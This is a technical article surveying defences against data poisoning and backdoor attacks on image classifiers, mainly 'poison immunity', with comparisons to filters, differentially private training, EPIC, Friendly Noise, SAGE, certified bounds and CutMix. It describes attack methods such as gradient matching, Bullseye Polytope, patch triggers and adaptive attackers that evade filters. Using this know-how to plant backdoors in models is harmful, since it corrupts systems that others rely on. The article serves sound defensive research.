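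Both groups chose targets at random, which a real attacker wouldn't do. Xu and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded in 22% of attempts on one picture of a car and 99% on another. Networks had classified the first car correctly almost throughout clean training and had nearly always got the second wrong. The gap between easy and hard targets matters more when the attacker has few poisons. When poisons made up 0.1% of the training data, attacks on pictures of dogs succeeded 66% of the time for the images that networks classified least consistently and 26% for those they classified most consistently. A harder test of poison immunity would target only the most vulnerable images, since twenty random draws will include few of them.

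The attacker in these tests also needs to fool the network on only one photograph. Someone trying to get a suitcase past a scanner, by contrast, can't count on the machine scanning it from exactly the planned angle. Aghakhani and colleagues extended Bullseye Polytope to handle such variation by preparing the poisons against several pictures of the same object. On undefended networks, the extended attack worked on 50% of new pictures of that object.

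### Larger numbers of poisons

Geiping and colleagues also tested poison fractions of up to 10%, ten times the usual amount. This is the maximum possible on CIFAR-10 for attacks that take all their poisons from one class.

Defences that filter the data have particular trouble with larger numbers of poisons, since they usually assume that poisons are rare and look like outliers. Aghakhani and colleagues tested one filter that discards the images furthest from the centre of their class. With enough poisons, it had to discard so much of the dataset that the model's performance suffered. Poison immunity doesn't depend on poisons being rare. With s = 0.75, the simulation already poisons three quarters of each batch, far more than any attacker in these tests could.

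Liu and colleagues nevertheless list poison immunity among the defences that don't work against large numbers of poisons. Their own tests don't show whether this is true, because they attacked the defence with a poison fraction of only 1%.

### One simulated attack against all the others

Because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, Geiping and colleagues repeated the tests with gradient matching as the surrogate attack, whatever the real attacker used. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attack success rate was 3.3% with this surrogate, compared with 24.8% when the defense simulated the backdoor itself.

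It is surprising that training against an attack with no trigger gives such good protection against one that has a trigger. But the two attacks are more alike than they look, at least when the developer retrains only the last layer. In the example with two weights, the gradient on one training example was the error in the predicted probability multiplied by the input. The same holds for the last layer of a deep network, except that the input is now the internal representation f(x) and there is one error for each class. If e is the list of these errors, the gradient is

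e f(x)ᵀ

and the cosine between the gradients of a target t (with the wrong label) and a poison p is the product of two simpler cosines:

cos(gₜ, gₚ) = cos(eₜ, eₚ) × cos(f(t), f(p))

The attacker gives both images the same label, so their errors already tend to point in similar directions. To bring the product close to 1, the attacker mainly has to make the representations point the same way, which is nearly what feature collision does. A perfect feature collision makes the two gradients identical, because the last layer receives the same input for both images. Bullseye Polytope applies the same idea to an average over several poisons, and the hidden-trigger attack applies it to patched images in place of a single target. More generally, Liu and colleagues describe *MetaPoison*, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope as different ways of making poisons imitate the target's gradient or, in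 transfer learning, its representation.

This explains why gradient matching can stand in for the other attacks, but not why it did better than a simulation of the hidden-trigger attack itself. Saha and colleagues ran the hidden-trigger attack for 5,000 steps, but a simulation inside a training batch has time for only a few. Gradient matching probably did better because it gets further in those few steps, which makes it a stronger attack to train against.

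Gradient matching may not be the best surrogate for every dataset. Aghakhani and colleagues report an independent benchmark of the same attacks on two datasets. When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time and every other attack less than 3%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope had the highest success rate at 44%, 12 percentage points above gradient matching. The ranking of the attacks depends on the data, so a surrogate that covers the others on CIFAR-10 might not do so on another dataset. Success rates are also hard to interpret without the test conditions, since gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time on CIFAR-10 in that benchmark and 90% in the 2021 tests.

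### What happens inside the network

To see how the attacks and the defence work, Geiping and colleagues examined the networks' feature space, or internal representations. They found that the attacks move the poisons into the target's class, so in the otter example the network places the altered dog pictures among the otters. Training the network to label these pictures "dog" can then put the target on the wrong side of the boundary, as in feature collision.

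*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes a similar movement in the poisons' gradients. With a limited ε budget, only some poisons can match the target's gradient well enough to make the attack work. The gradients of those poisons move away from those of their own class and become isolated, and the paper's defence drops isolated examples during training.

Poison immunity keeps the suspicious examples but adds correctly labelled ones. A batch contains simulated poisons that imitate otters, together with real, correctly labelled otters. The network can fit both only if it distinguishes them, which presumably pushes it towards features that an attacker can't imitate with small changes to the pixels.

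The other possible explanation is that the defence spoils the real poisons by altering them. Liu and colleagues showed that such disturbance can be enough, using a defence with no simulated attacker. It adds two kinds of noise to every training image: a fixed pattern, computed to be as large as possible without changing the network's predictions much, and random noise that changes at every step. With some types of random noise, this reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 75% to 0%. Random noise alone, at twice the strength, reduced it to between 0% and 5%. Almost any sufficiently large change to the pixels of carefully computed poisons seems to break them.

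One of the 2021 tests distinguishes between the two explanations. Geiping and colleagues trained a base network with poison immunity, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data in the ordinary way, without disturbing the poisons. The attack succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 90% to 100% for targeted attacks on undefended networks in the same scenario. Most of the protection in this case must therefore come from what the base network had learned. An organisation could train a resistant base network once and publish it, so that people who adapt it get some protection without running the defence themselves.

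### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who doesn't know about poison immunity will prepare poisons on an ordinary surrogate model. The surrogate's gradients differ from those of the network that the victim trains, so the poisons fail. Geiping and colleagues point out that this failure is weak evidence for the defence, because most changes to the training procedure, including a different learning rate, would have the same effect.

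Geiping and colleagues' adaptive attack removes this advantage. The attacker also trains the surrogate model with poison immunity, using the victim's settings, and then computes the poisons on it. The surrogate gives a much better estimate of the target's gradient, or of its representation if the attack is a feature collision. They used this attacker wherever they could, so gradient matching's success rate fell from 90% to 0% even though the attacker knew about the defence.

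Geiping and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepares for the victim's program to perturb the real poisons again during training, much as the attacker in *Witches' Brew* prepares for random crops and flips. They added the defence's simulated attack to the attacker's search for poisons, as an extra random change to the images. This made the attack weaker. They attribute this to gradient masking, which means that the gradients are no longer useful for improving the poisons. A crop or flip doesn't depend on the attacker's changes to the image, but the simulated attack computes a new perturbation each time from the current poisons, so a pixel change that helps at one step may be useless at the next. At test time, adding further perturbations during the search for an adversarial image similarly makes the search less effective.

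Effective poisons may still exist that this search method can't find. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the defence changes the feature space so much that other adaptive attacks would struggle as well, but the attackers they describe all use existing attack objectives and either change the surrogate model or add a perturbation during the search. An attacker could also change the objective. *MetaPoison* would have been a natural starting point, since it already looks ahead and could do so on networks trained with the defence. The 2021 test used ready-made poisons, so it couldn't try this.

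Retraining the surrogate model has worked well against a related defence. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, attacked ordinary adversarial training. The defender trained against perturbations of up to 2/255, while the attacker could alter 4% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255. Standard gradient matching never succeeded against ResNet-18. The researchers then trained the surrogate model adversarially and rewarded poisons that already had a high loss, because the defender's perturbation, which also raises the loss, would alter them less. The success rate rose to 62.5%, but it was 0% when the victim used a different architecture.

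The attacker in that experiment had eight times the budget that the defender had trained for. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack on an unmodified target can work only if the attacker's budget is larger than the one the defender trained for. A defender using poison immunity has to guess the attacker's budget too, and could guess too low.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the length of training can determine whether the attack succeeds. They trained networks on a single poisoned dataset, eight times for each length. The attack never succeeded with 40 epochs of training, succeeded in 62.5% of runs with 60, and succeeded in every run with 80. They attribute this to the longer runs overfitting the training data, including the poisons. The 2021 tests of poison immunity used an informed attacker but only 40 epochs of training. Liu and colleagues tested the same defence with 80 epochs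 but do not describe adapting their attack to it.

The attacks may also be weaker than they could be. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) reports that its defence made the leading clean-label attacks ineffective. The paper takes this as a sign that existing attacks don't make full use of a budget of 16/255, and calls for research on the worst attacker that this budget allows. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on poison immunity, or any other new attack designed specifically to defeat it, since 2021. Its inventors seem to have run the only tests of the method against an informed attacker.

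## The cost in clean accuracy and computing time

Poison immunity makes a network somewhat less accurate on ordinary images and much slower to train. Both drawbacks apply whether or not anyone attacks, so it matters how much accuracy and training time other defences sacrifice for the same protection. Geiping and colleagues compared several of them against one attack, Bullseye Polytope. The attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255, and the developer retrained only the last layer.

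| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 min |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.25 | 90% | 91.24% | 31 min |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.5 | 70% | 89.83% | 35 min |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.64% | 40 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ε = 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% | 43 min |

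With s = 0.75, poison immunity stopped 18 of the 20 attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The network misclassified 11.4% of clean images instead of 8.0%, about 41% more mistakes. Ordinary adversarial training stopped 19 of the 20, which is no real difference, but it nearly tripled the error rate at the smaller budget and raised it fivefold at the larger one.

The gap probably arises because ordinary adversarial training makes every image as hard as possible to classify, while poison immunity alters images only to imitate the targets. Poison immunity also leaves about a quarter of each batch unaltered at s = 0.75, whereas ordinary adversarial training leaves none.

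Defending the base network accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. When Geiping and colleagues defended only the base network, accuracy was 88.66%, practically the same as when they used the defence throughout.

### What s and ε control

The mixing probability s sets how many images the program alters, and ε sets how far it may alter each one. A higher s slows training because the program has more images to alter.

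Protection didn't rise evenly with s. Raising s from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and the attacker still succeeded 70% of the time. The next increase lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points and cut the attacker's success rate to 10%. In Liu and colleagues' test, which trained the network from scratch, s = 0.25 already limited gradient matching to a 15% success rate. Geiping and colleagues point out that retraining only the last layer gives a defence less control over the model, which may be why it needs a higher s there. A value of s tuned for one kind of training may therefore not work for another.

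ε is harder to choose, because the right value depends on the attacker. In this test the defender and the attacker both used 16/255, so the defender had in effect guessed correctly. A real attacker doesn't announce a budget, and the defender can't measure it from the poisons without first finding them.

The defender has to guess the attacker's ε, and a guess that is too low leaves the model vulnerable. Geiping and colleagues found that an attacker can get past ordinary adversarial training by adding the defender's kind of noise while preparing the poisons, but that this helps only if the defender's ε is smaller than the attacker's. A guess that is too high lowers accuracy unnecessarily. In the table, doubling ε reduced accuracy under ordinary adversarial training by another 19 points, with no measurable gain in protection. For availability poisoning, a theorem links the two sides' budgets,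 and the choice of ε also affects whether backdoors survive ordinary adversarial training, but the defender doesn't know the attacker's ε in either case.

### Differentially private training

Another way to resist poisons is to limit how much any training example can influence the model. Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal data, makes this precise. Let A and B be two datasets that differ in one example, M a randomised training procedure, and S any set of possible trained models. The procedure is differentially private if

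P[M(A) is in S] ≤ e^λ · P[M(B) is in S] + δ

for every such A, B and S. A small λ means that swapping one example hardly changes the odds of any outcome, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. (Privacy researchers usually write ε for λ, but it has nothing to do with the pixel budget.)

The guarantee is strong against one poison but weakens as the number of poisons grows. If δ is 0 and the attacker changes k examples, the factor grows to e^(kλ). With 500 poisons and λ = 0.01, that is e⁵, or about 148. A misclassification that would happen in one training run out of 1,000 on clean data could then happen in up to 148 out of 1,000. Protecting against 500 poisons therefore requires a very small λ.

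Developers usually get differential privacy by changing stochastic gradient descent. They clip each example's gradient to a maximum length and add random noise to the sum before updating the parameters. A smaller λ requires more noise, which makes the model worse. Geiping and colleagues used a looser variant that clips the gradient of the whole batch, which dampens the effect of poisons but doesn't provide the formal guarantee.

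Differentially private training did badly in the Bullseye Polytope test. At the two lower noise levels, 0.0001 and 0.001, the attack still succeeded every time, with accuracy at 92.72% and 91.26%. At 0.01 it succeeded 85% of the time and accuracy fell to 69.78%, so the defender lost 22 points of accuracy to stop three attacks out of 20. When Liu and colleagues trained from scratch, the method held gradient matching to a 5% success rate, but accuracy was only 75.70%, compared with 93.50% undefended. Its one clear advantage is speed, since clipping and adding noise take almost no extra time. Geiping and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the method's generality, since it guards against any change to an example, while a poisoner can make only certain kinds.

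### Filters

The comparison included three filters, which discard suspected poisons before the final training run:

- Spectral signatures looks at the network's internal representations f(x) of the images in a class and finds the direction v along which they vary most. It scores each image by (v · (f(x) − μ))², where μ is the class average, and discards the images with the highest scores.
- Activation clustering divides each class into two groups according to the activations in the network's final layers and treats the smaller group as poisoned.
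- Deep k-NN looks up the k images whose internal representations are nearest to a given image. If the commonest label among them differs from the image's own, it treats the image as a poison.

Two of the filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, beat poison immunity on every measure. Both stopped all 20 attacks and took no more than ten minutes, with accuracy at 92.09% and 91.34% respectively. Deep k-NN kept accuracy at 91.94% but let 75% of the attacks through and took three and a half hours.

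Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favored the filters. They gave spectral signatures and deep k-NN the exact number of poisons in the data, which no real defender would know. (Activation clustering doesn't need the number.) The attack, Bullseye Polytope, was also easy to filter because it clusters 500 poisons around a single target in the internal representation.

Filters did worse when the network trained from scratch, because gradient matching works without placing the poisons next to the target in feature space. In Geiping and colleagues' plots of that space, the poisons gathered on the side opposite the target and moved the boundary between the classes. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), deep k-NN found an average of 176 out of 500 poisons for Bullseye Polytope but only 39 for gradient matching, at a budget of 16/255. When Liu and colleagues trained from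 scratch, gradient matching succeeded 75% of the time against deep k-NN, the same as with no defence. Activation clustering lowered the success rate to 45% but also reduced accuracy by almost six points.

Filters are also vulnerable regardless of the training scenario, because an informed attacker can compute whatever score the defender uses to flag odd-looking images and search for poisons that keep it low.

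### Sixteen times as long

Poison immunity greatly increases computing time when a model is trained from scratch. On a single graphics card, an undefended ResNet-18 took about 16 minutes to train, while a defended one took 4 hours and 14 minutes, about sixteen times as long. At that rate, a training run that normally takes a week would take nearly four months. Clean accuracy also fell, from 92.01% to 88.32%.

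The five steps of simulated attack before every update take up most of the computing time. When Geiping and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of an existing network, the defence took 4 hours 20 minutes with gradient matching as the simulated attack and one hour with the simpler Bullseye Polytope, at nearly the same accuracy. But training with gradient matching protected against the widest range of attacks, so the faster option may protect against fewer.

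The informed attacker must also train a surrogate model with the same defence, which takes another four hours, before spending about five minutes preparing the poisons. A single trial from scratch therefore used about eight hours of computing. Each result needed 20 trials, and the computing time may be one reason why nobody has run hundreds of them.

### EPIC and Friendly Noise

Two defences from 2022 aim for similar protection with much less computing time and a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, drops training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. Friendly Noise, from Liu and colleagues, combines a fixed pattern with random noise. The same three researchers developed both defences, and Liu and colleagues included both in their 80-epoch test of gradient matching on networks trained from scratch.

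| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison immunity, s = 0.25 | 15% | 93.27% | 2 h 39 min |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.5 | 10% | 92.83% | 3 h 41 min |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.75 | 0% | 91.29% | 4 h 30 min |
| EPIC | 0% | 90.04% | 48 min |
| Friendly Noise | 0% | 91.52% | 37 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 60% | 92.03% | 2 h 37 min |

In this test, poison immunity at s = 0.75 lowered accuracy by 2.2 points from the undefended 93.50%, less than the 3.7-point drop in the 2021 test, which used half as many epochs. At s = 0.25 it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and still stopped 17 of 20 attacks. Friendly Noise was 0.2 points more accurate than poison immunity at the strongest setting, a difference too small to be meaningful. Its main advantage is that it finished about seven times faster.

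Ordinary adversarial training had high accuracy here but gave little protection, quite unlike its result in the Bullseye Polytope test. The 92% accuracy suggests that the defender used a small ε, and if so, this result shows the effect of guessing ε too low.

Friendly Noise, which takes less computing time, did less well when Liu and colleagues tested it against Bullseye Polytope with a retrained last layer. The attack succeeded 35% of the time, and accuracy dropped to 79.35%. With poison immunity, under nearly the same conditions, the attack succeeded 10% of the time and accuracy was 88.64%. With 20 trials each, the difference in attack success could be chance, but the nine-point gap in accuracy is too large for that. Friendly Noise is the better choice for training from scratch, and poison immunity for retraining a last layer, unless a filter is enough.

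Han and colleagues found that when a network was trained from scratch on data containing gradient-matching poisons, EPIC discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images, including only about 60 of the 500 poisons. The attack still failed 19 times out of 20. This fits the claim behind EPIC that only a few poisons make an attack work, but discarding 40% of the training set might by itself be enough to disrupt a carefully prepared attack.

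### How researchers test defences

Defences can rarely be compared by running time. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences that appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2025, and found that only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. About 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and 73% relied on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits. The 2021 paper on poison immunity did better than most because it reported running times and tested informed attackers, but nearly all its evidence comes from one small dataset and one type of network.

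Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 15 defences and five backdoor attacks. Results on one dataset were a poor guide to results on another. Meta-Sift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet. It kept accuracy between 66% and 80% there and held the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. On CIFAR-100, which has images the same small size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, accuracy with Meta-Sift was about 12%. Three other defences failed to finish within ten hours.

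Spectral signatures, which worked so well against Bullseye Polytope, did poorly against these backdoors. With 1% of CIFAR-100 poisoned, the attacks succeeded 64% of the time on average and accuracy was 58%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that careful tuning might have helped some of them. They also found that many defences lower accuracy when there is no attack, and they urge researchers to report this loss.

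Poison immunity wasn't tested on a dataset larger than CIFAR-10, where the loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller. The sixteenfold slowdown would matter much more on a larger dataset.

### Filtering with a few confirmed poisons

Poison immunity doesn't require the defender to know which images are clean, but SAGE, Han and colleagues' method, requires a few that have been checked, including some confirmed poisons. On CIFAR-10, the defender needs 22 such images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

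SAGE compares every other training image with these 22, using a separate network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 to place similar images close together. The estimated probability that image i is a poison is a weighted average over the checked images j:

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Here sim is the cosine between the two images' representations, gⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ sets how heavily the closest matches count. SAGE discards the image if the result is at least 0.5. It can't overfit the 22 images because it fits no parameters to them.

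Against Bullseye Polytope at 16/255, SAGE removed an average of 496 of the 500 poisons, along with about 340 clean images. Attack success fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.8%. Against gradient matching from scratch, attack success fell from 95% to 5%, but accuracy fell by five points. Lost data can't explain much of that drop, because SAGE discarded less than 2% of the images, and all the other defences in the test also lost four to seven points. The separate network takes half an hour to train and only needs to be trained once. Filtering a dataset then takes four minutes.

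These figures are better than poison immunity's for the last-layer attack, though Han and colleagues didn't compare the two directly. But SAGE needs two confirmed poisons, and finding them requires slow forensic work on each image. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. SAGE also discarded between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, instead of about 200, when they picked the clean images for the defender to check at random rather than evenly across the classes.

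SAGE has not yet been tested against an informed attacker. The most worrying one would make the poisons differ from each other, so that two confirmed examples reveal little about the other 498. Each poison would probably be weaker, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Simulated attacks and certified bounds

These success rates all come from attacks that somebody ran, so a cleverer attack may still work even if 20 others fail. A certified bound is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds by tracking every network that training could produce under any permitted tampering.

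Let Θ be a set that contains all the parameters training could reach, whichever permitted changes the attacker makes to the data. For any measure of harm J,

max over permitted datasets of J(trained parameters) ≤ max over θ in Θ of J(θ)

If every θ in Θ gives a test image its correct label, no permitted poisoning can make the model misclassify that image. The simplest Θ is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The program widens the box as necessary at every training step.

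In the earlier example with two weights, the weights start at 0, the step size is 1, and the attacker can move each coordinate of the training point (0, 1) by up to 0.5. The first step adds half of the poisoned point to the weights, so w₁ ends up between −0.25 and 0.25, and w₂ between 0.25 and 0.75. The target (1, 0) has the sum w₁, which could be positive or negative, so there is no certificate for it. The input (0.5, 1) has the sum 0.5w₁ + w₂, which is at least 0.125, so no permitted poison can keep it out of class 1 after this step.

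After a second step, the box's upper limit for w₂ is 1.5, although no real poison can push w₂ beyond about 1.12. The calculation combines the largest possible training point with the largest possible prediction error, but these can't occur together, because a larger point makes the model more confident and shrinks its error. Such overestimates accumulate with each step until the box is too wide to prove anything.

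Exact calculations give much tighter bounds but take far longer. Sosnin and colleagues trained a model with ten parameters on 128 points for 14 steps and let the attacker flip one label. Computing an interval for each parameter took about two seconds, and the widths of the intervals added up to 340. An exact calculation took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.

The box method typically increases training time by less than a factor of two, so it takes much less computing time than poison immunity, but its guarantees are modest. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that sorted retinal scans into normal and abnormal. Once an attacker could alter about 500 of the 6,000 images in each batch by slightly more than 0.02, the accuracy they could guarantee was lower than the network's accuracy before retraining. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they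 usually do, that change is about 5/255, less than a third of the change allowed in the Bullseye Polytope test.

The certificate covers a more knowledgeable attacker than poison immunity simulates. The bounds hold for one fixed set of initial parameters and one fixed order of the data, and the attacker may know both. In principle, someone could compute the bounds for a network trained with poison immunity, since the method applies to any gradient-based training. But each simulated attack would presumably loosen the bounds further, and Sosnin and colleagues found that the guarantees generally weaken as networks get wider or deeper. Their largest experiments retrained only the final layers of fairly small networks.

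## Simulating patch triggers

Poison immunity was designed for attacks that change every pixel slightly, so training against those attacks doesn't include changes as large as turning a black pixel white. To prepare a network for patch triggers, the simulated attacker needs a limit on how many pixels it changes, but not on how much it changes each one.

To simulate patch triggers, Geiping and colleagues keep the same formula and change only the set of permitted changes, so that the patch goes on both the simulated poisons and the simulated targets. Finding the worst patch is much harder than finding the worst small change to the pixels. When pixels can move only slightly, the gradient at the original image is a fair guide to the effect of any permitted change. A patch can take any colours, so the gradient at one pattern is a poor guide to the effect of a very different one. Position and shape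 also don't vary smoothly. A 4-by-4 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 841 places, and if each of its 48 colour values is either 0 or 255, there are about 280 trillion possible patterns for each place.

### A patch in the corner

In the 2021 test, the attacker picked a class, such as dogs, and stamped a 4-by-4 patch in the lower right corner of 2,500 training pictures of dogs, which is 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set and half of its dogs. The labels stayed correct. After training, Geiping and colleagues put the same patch in the same corner of 1,000 test images and counted how many the network labelled "dog". They again averaged the results over 20 trials.

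The experiments used two triggers. One was random noise with every colour value set to 0 or 255, which gives brightly coloured dots unlike anything in a photograph. The other was the Firefox logo, chosen because it resembles ordinary image content. Little of the logo except its colours survives at 4 by 4 pixels, so this is mainly a test of a trigger that could pass for part of a picture.

Without a defence, the noise trigger succeeded 69.9% of the time and the logo 79.7%. None of the three filters brought either figure below 68%, probably because poisons that make up half a class are no longer outliers. Differentially private training reduced the noise trigger's success to 50%, but the logo then succeeded 94% of the time.

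### Four simulated triggers

The defender doesn't know the patch, its position or the attacker's class. In the simplest simulation, the program generates a rectangle of random noise for each class, with sides of 3 to 12 pixels and a random position. It then picks pairs of classes at random and applies the patches to their images, imitating what the attacker does to training and test images. If images of dogs and trucks have the same patch and keep their true labels, the network can't lower its loss by treating the patch as a sign of a dog.

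Geiping and colleagues compared this with three variants. One used larger noise rectangles, with sides of 8 to 28 pixels. Another kept the random shape and position but adjusted the colours with five steps of gradient matching. The last replaced the noise with a 16-by-16 piece of another picture in the batch.

| Simulated trigger | Success of noise trigger | Success of logo trigger | Clean accuracy (average) | Training time |
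|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.7% | 17 min |
| Noise patches | 29.8% | 66.1% | 91.9% | 20 min |
| Larger noise patches | 33.9% | 54.5% | 89.0% | 20 min |
| Optimised patches | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.9% | 6 h |
| Image patches | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.3% | 17 min |

Training with noise patches more than halved the success of the noise trigger without reducing accuracy, but it reduced the success of the logo trigger much less. The network had learned to ignore noise, but not small foreign patterns in general. An attacker who knew about this defence would choose a logo, so 66% is the fairer measure of its protection.

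Image patches worked equally well against both triggers, took no extra time and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Geiping and colleagues describe noise patches as the best defence against the noise trigger, but in their results image patches did better, by less than the margin of error.

The remaining 26% success rate is still high. If a network with 91% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly, it would give any particular wrong label to only about 1% of images. An attacker can also try again with another picture. If each attempt succeeded independently 26% of the time, five attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one success. Geiping and colleagues suggest that a stronger attacker might do better by optimising the trigger's contents, but they tested only the two fixed patterns.

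### Why optimising the patch didn't help

Training with the optimised patches took about 22 times as long as training with image patches, and the results are indistinguishable from those with no defence. This is odd, because gradient matching had been the best surrogate against attacks that change every pixel slightly. Geiping and colleagues had compared that result to Mądry and colleagues' finding that training against the strongest test-time attack also protects against weaker ones.

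Geiping and colleagues offer three possible reasons: gradient matching may be the wrong objective for a patch, the search settings may have been poor, or the search may need to cover position and shape as well as colour. The objective does look ill suited, because gradient matching helps poisons imitate a target they don't resemble, whereas in a patch attack the poisons and targets already share the pattern that links them. The settings look weak too, because the search took only five steps of size 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that moves each value by at most about 5% of its range, far too little to turn one pattern into another.

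A lack of variety may also have contributed. Patches tuned to one network's weak points might resemble each other and look nothing like the attacker's noise or logo. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar when they trained with a crude one-step attack.

Nobody measured whether the optimised patches were better triggers than random ones, and more computing doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger, so the result doesn't refute the rule that a stronger surrogate gives a stronger defence. But the rule is of little use to a defender who can't find the strongest attack. For patches, sampling a wide variety of plausible triggers worked better than a poor search for the most damaging one.

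### Mixup, cutout and CutMix

With corrected labels, the winning simulation is identical to CutMix, a data augmentation from 2019. Augmentations are routine alterations of training images that help a network generalise. The simulated attack pastes a 16-by-16 patch of one image into another, covering a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image. Geiping and colleagues corrected the labels to match, so a dog picture with a patch of truck would be labelled 75% dog and 25% truck.

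Two other familiar augmentations also turn out to be simulated attacks. If the pasted patch is plain grey, the result is cutout, which blanks out part of each image. Mixup corresponds to a watermark attack, in which the attacker lays a faint copy of the target over a poison. It blends two images and their labels:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

A watermark with 20% opacity corresponds to λ = 0.8 in mixup. The match is closer for the images than for the labels, because mixup also blends the labels, while a simulated poison normally keeps its own label.

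*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed mixup and CutMix as defences. In its backdoor test, CutMix greatly weakened the attack and raised validation accuracy by 9%, though that gain didn't recur in the 2021 test. The work on poison immunity therefore mainly helped explain a known defence against patches.

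CutMix could break a backdoor in two ways. A piece cut from a poisoned dog picture may carry the trigger into a truck picture, which weakens the trigger's link with dogs. But this can't happen often, because if the 16-by-16 piece always lies wholly inside the image, only one of its 289 possible positions contains the entire corner patch. The second, more likely way is that the network learns not to let any one small region decide the label.

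Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, tried to spread the trigger deliberately. They worked on semi-supervised learning, where a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In their setting, the attacker poisons only the unlabelled images. Their program blends unlabelled images with clean labelled ones using mixup, giving the labelled image more weight. The trigger remains intact in the blend, so a trigger meant for birds also appears in pictures labelled mostly "horse".

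Wang and colleagues' full method cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%, but mixup contributed little to this reduction. They had already reduced attack success from about 90% to 1% by blurring the images and training the network on which classes an image does *not* belong to. These two measures lowered clean accuracy, so they added mixup to recover it.

*Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) gives the reasoning behind all these defences. A trigger creates a backdoor only because it comes with the attacker's label. With the true label, the same altered image is ordinary augmented data. A defender who had the trigger could therefore remove the backdoor by retraining the model on triggered images with their true labels. Because the defender doesn't have the trigger, the method uses mixup instead.

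### Backdoors and natural features

Choosing a stand-in for the trigger requires assumptions about what the trigger is like. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no backdoor defence can avoid such assumptions. Many defences borrow from robust statistics and treat poisoned examples as outliers. That field's guarantees depend on knowing how normal data is distributed, which nobody knows for photographs. Without that knowledge, they argue, a trigger is no different from any other feature of the data, such as a cat's ears.

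Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The altered pictures looked fairly realistic. After training on them, the network leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Triggers can also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can sway a network trained on the unaltered ImageNet data towards "tennis ball", and adding antlers tends to make CIFAR-10 networks answer "deer". The data alone gives no reason to flag the hats but not the antlers.

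The same reasoning applies to the Firefox logo. Suppose half the dog pictures in a dataset have a small logo in the corner. An attacker may have put it there, or the pictures may come from a breeders' website that adds its logo to every picture. The two datasets could be identical, and a network would learn the same link between logo and dog from both. To call that link a backdoor, the defender has to decide that a logo in the corner shouldn't affect the label.

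Simulating a trigger builds this kind of decision into training. A defender who uses noise patches assumes that random specks of colour are irrelevant, which doesn't cover the logo. One who uses CutMix assumes that a patch should count only in proportion to its area, which covers both triggers. That assumption can be wrong, since a tennis ball may fill only a small part of a picture correctly labelled "tennis ball". It also barely applies to triggers that aren't confined to one region. Abbasi and colleagues describe some that blend a faint pattern into the whole image, and others that a generator tailors to each input.

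Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average output, measured by how strongly it favours the given label, on images with some feature when k training images have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For a successful backdoor, g is low with no poisons and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger first.

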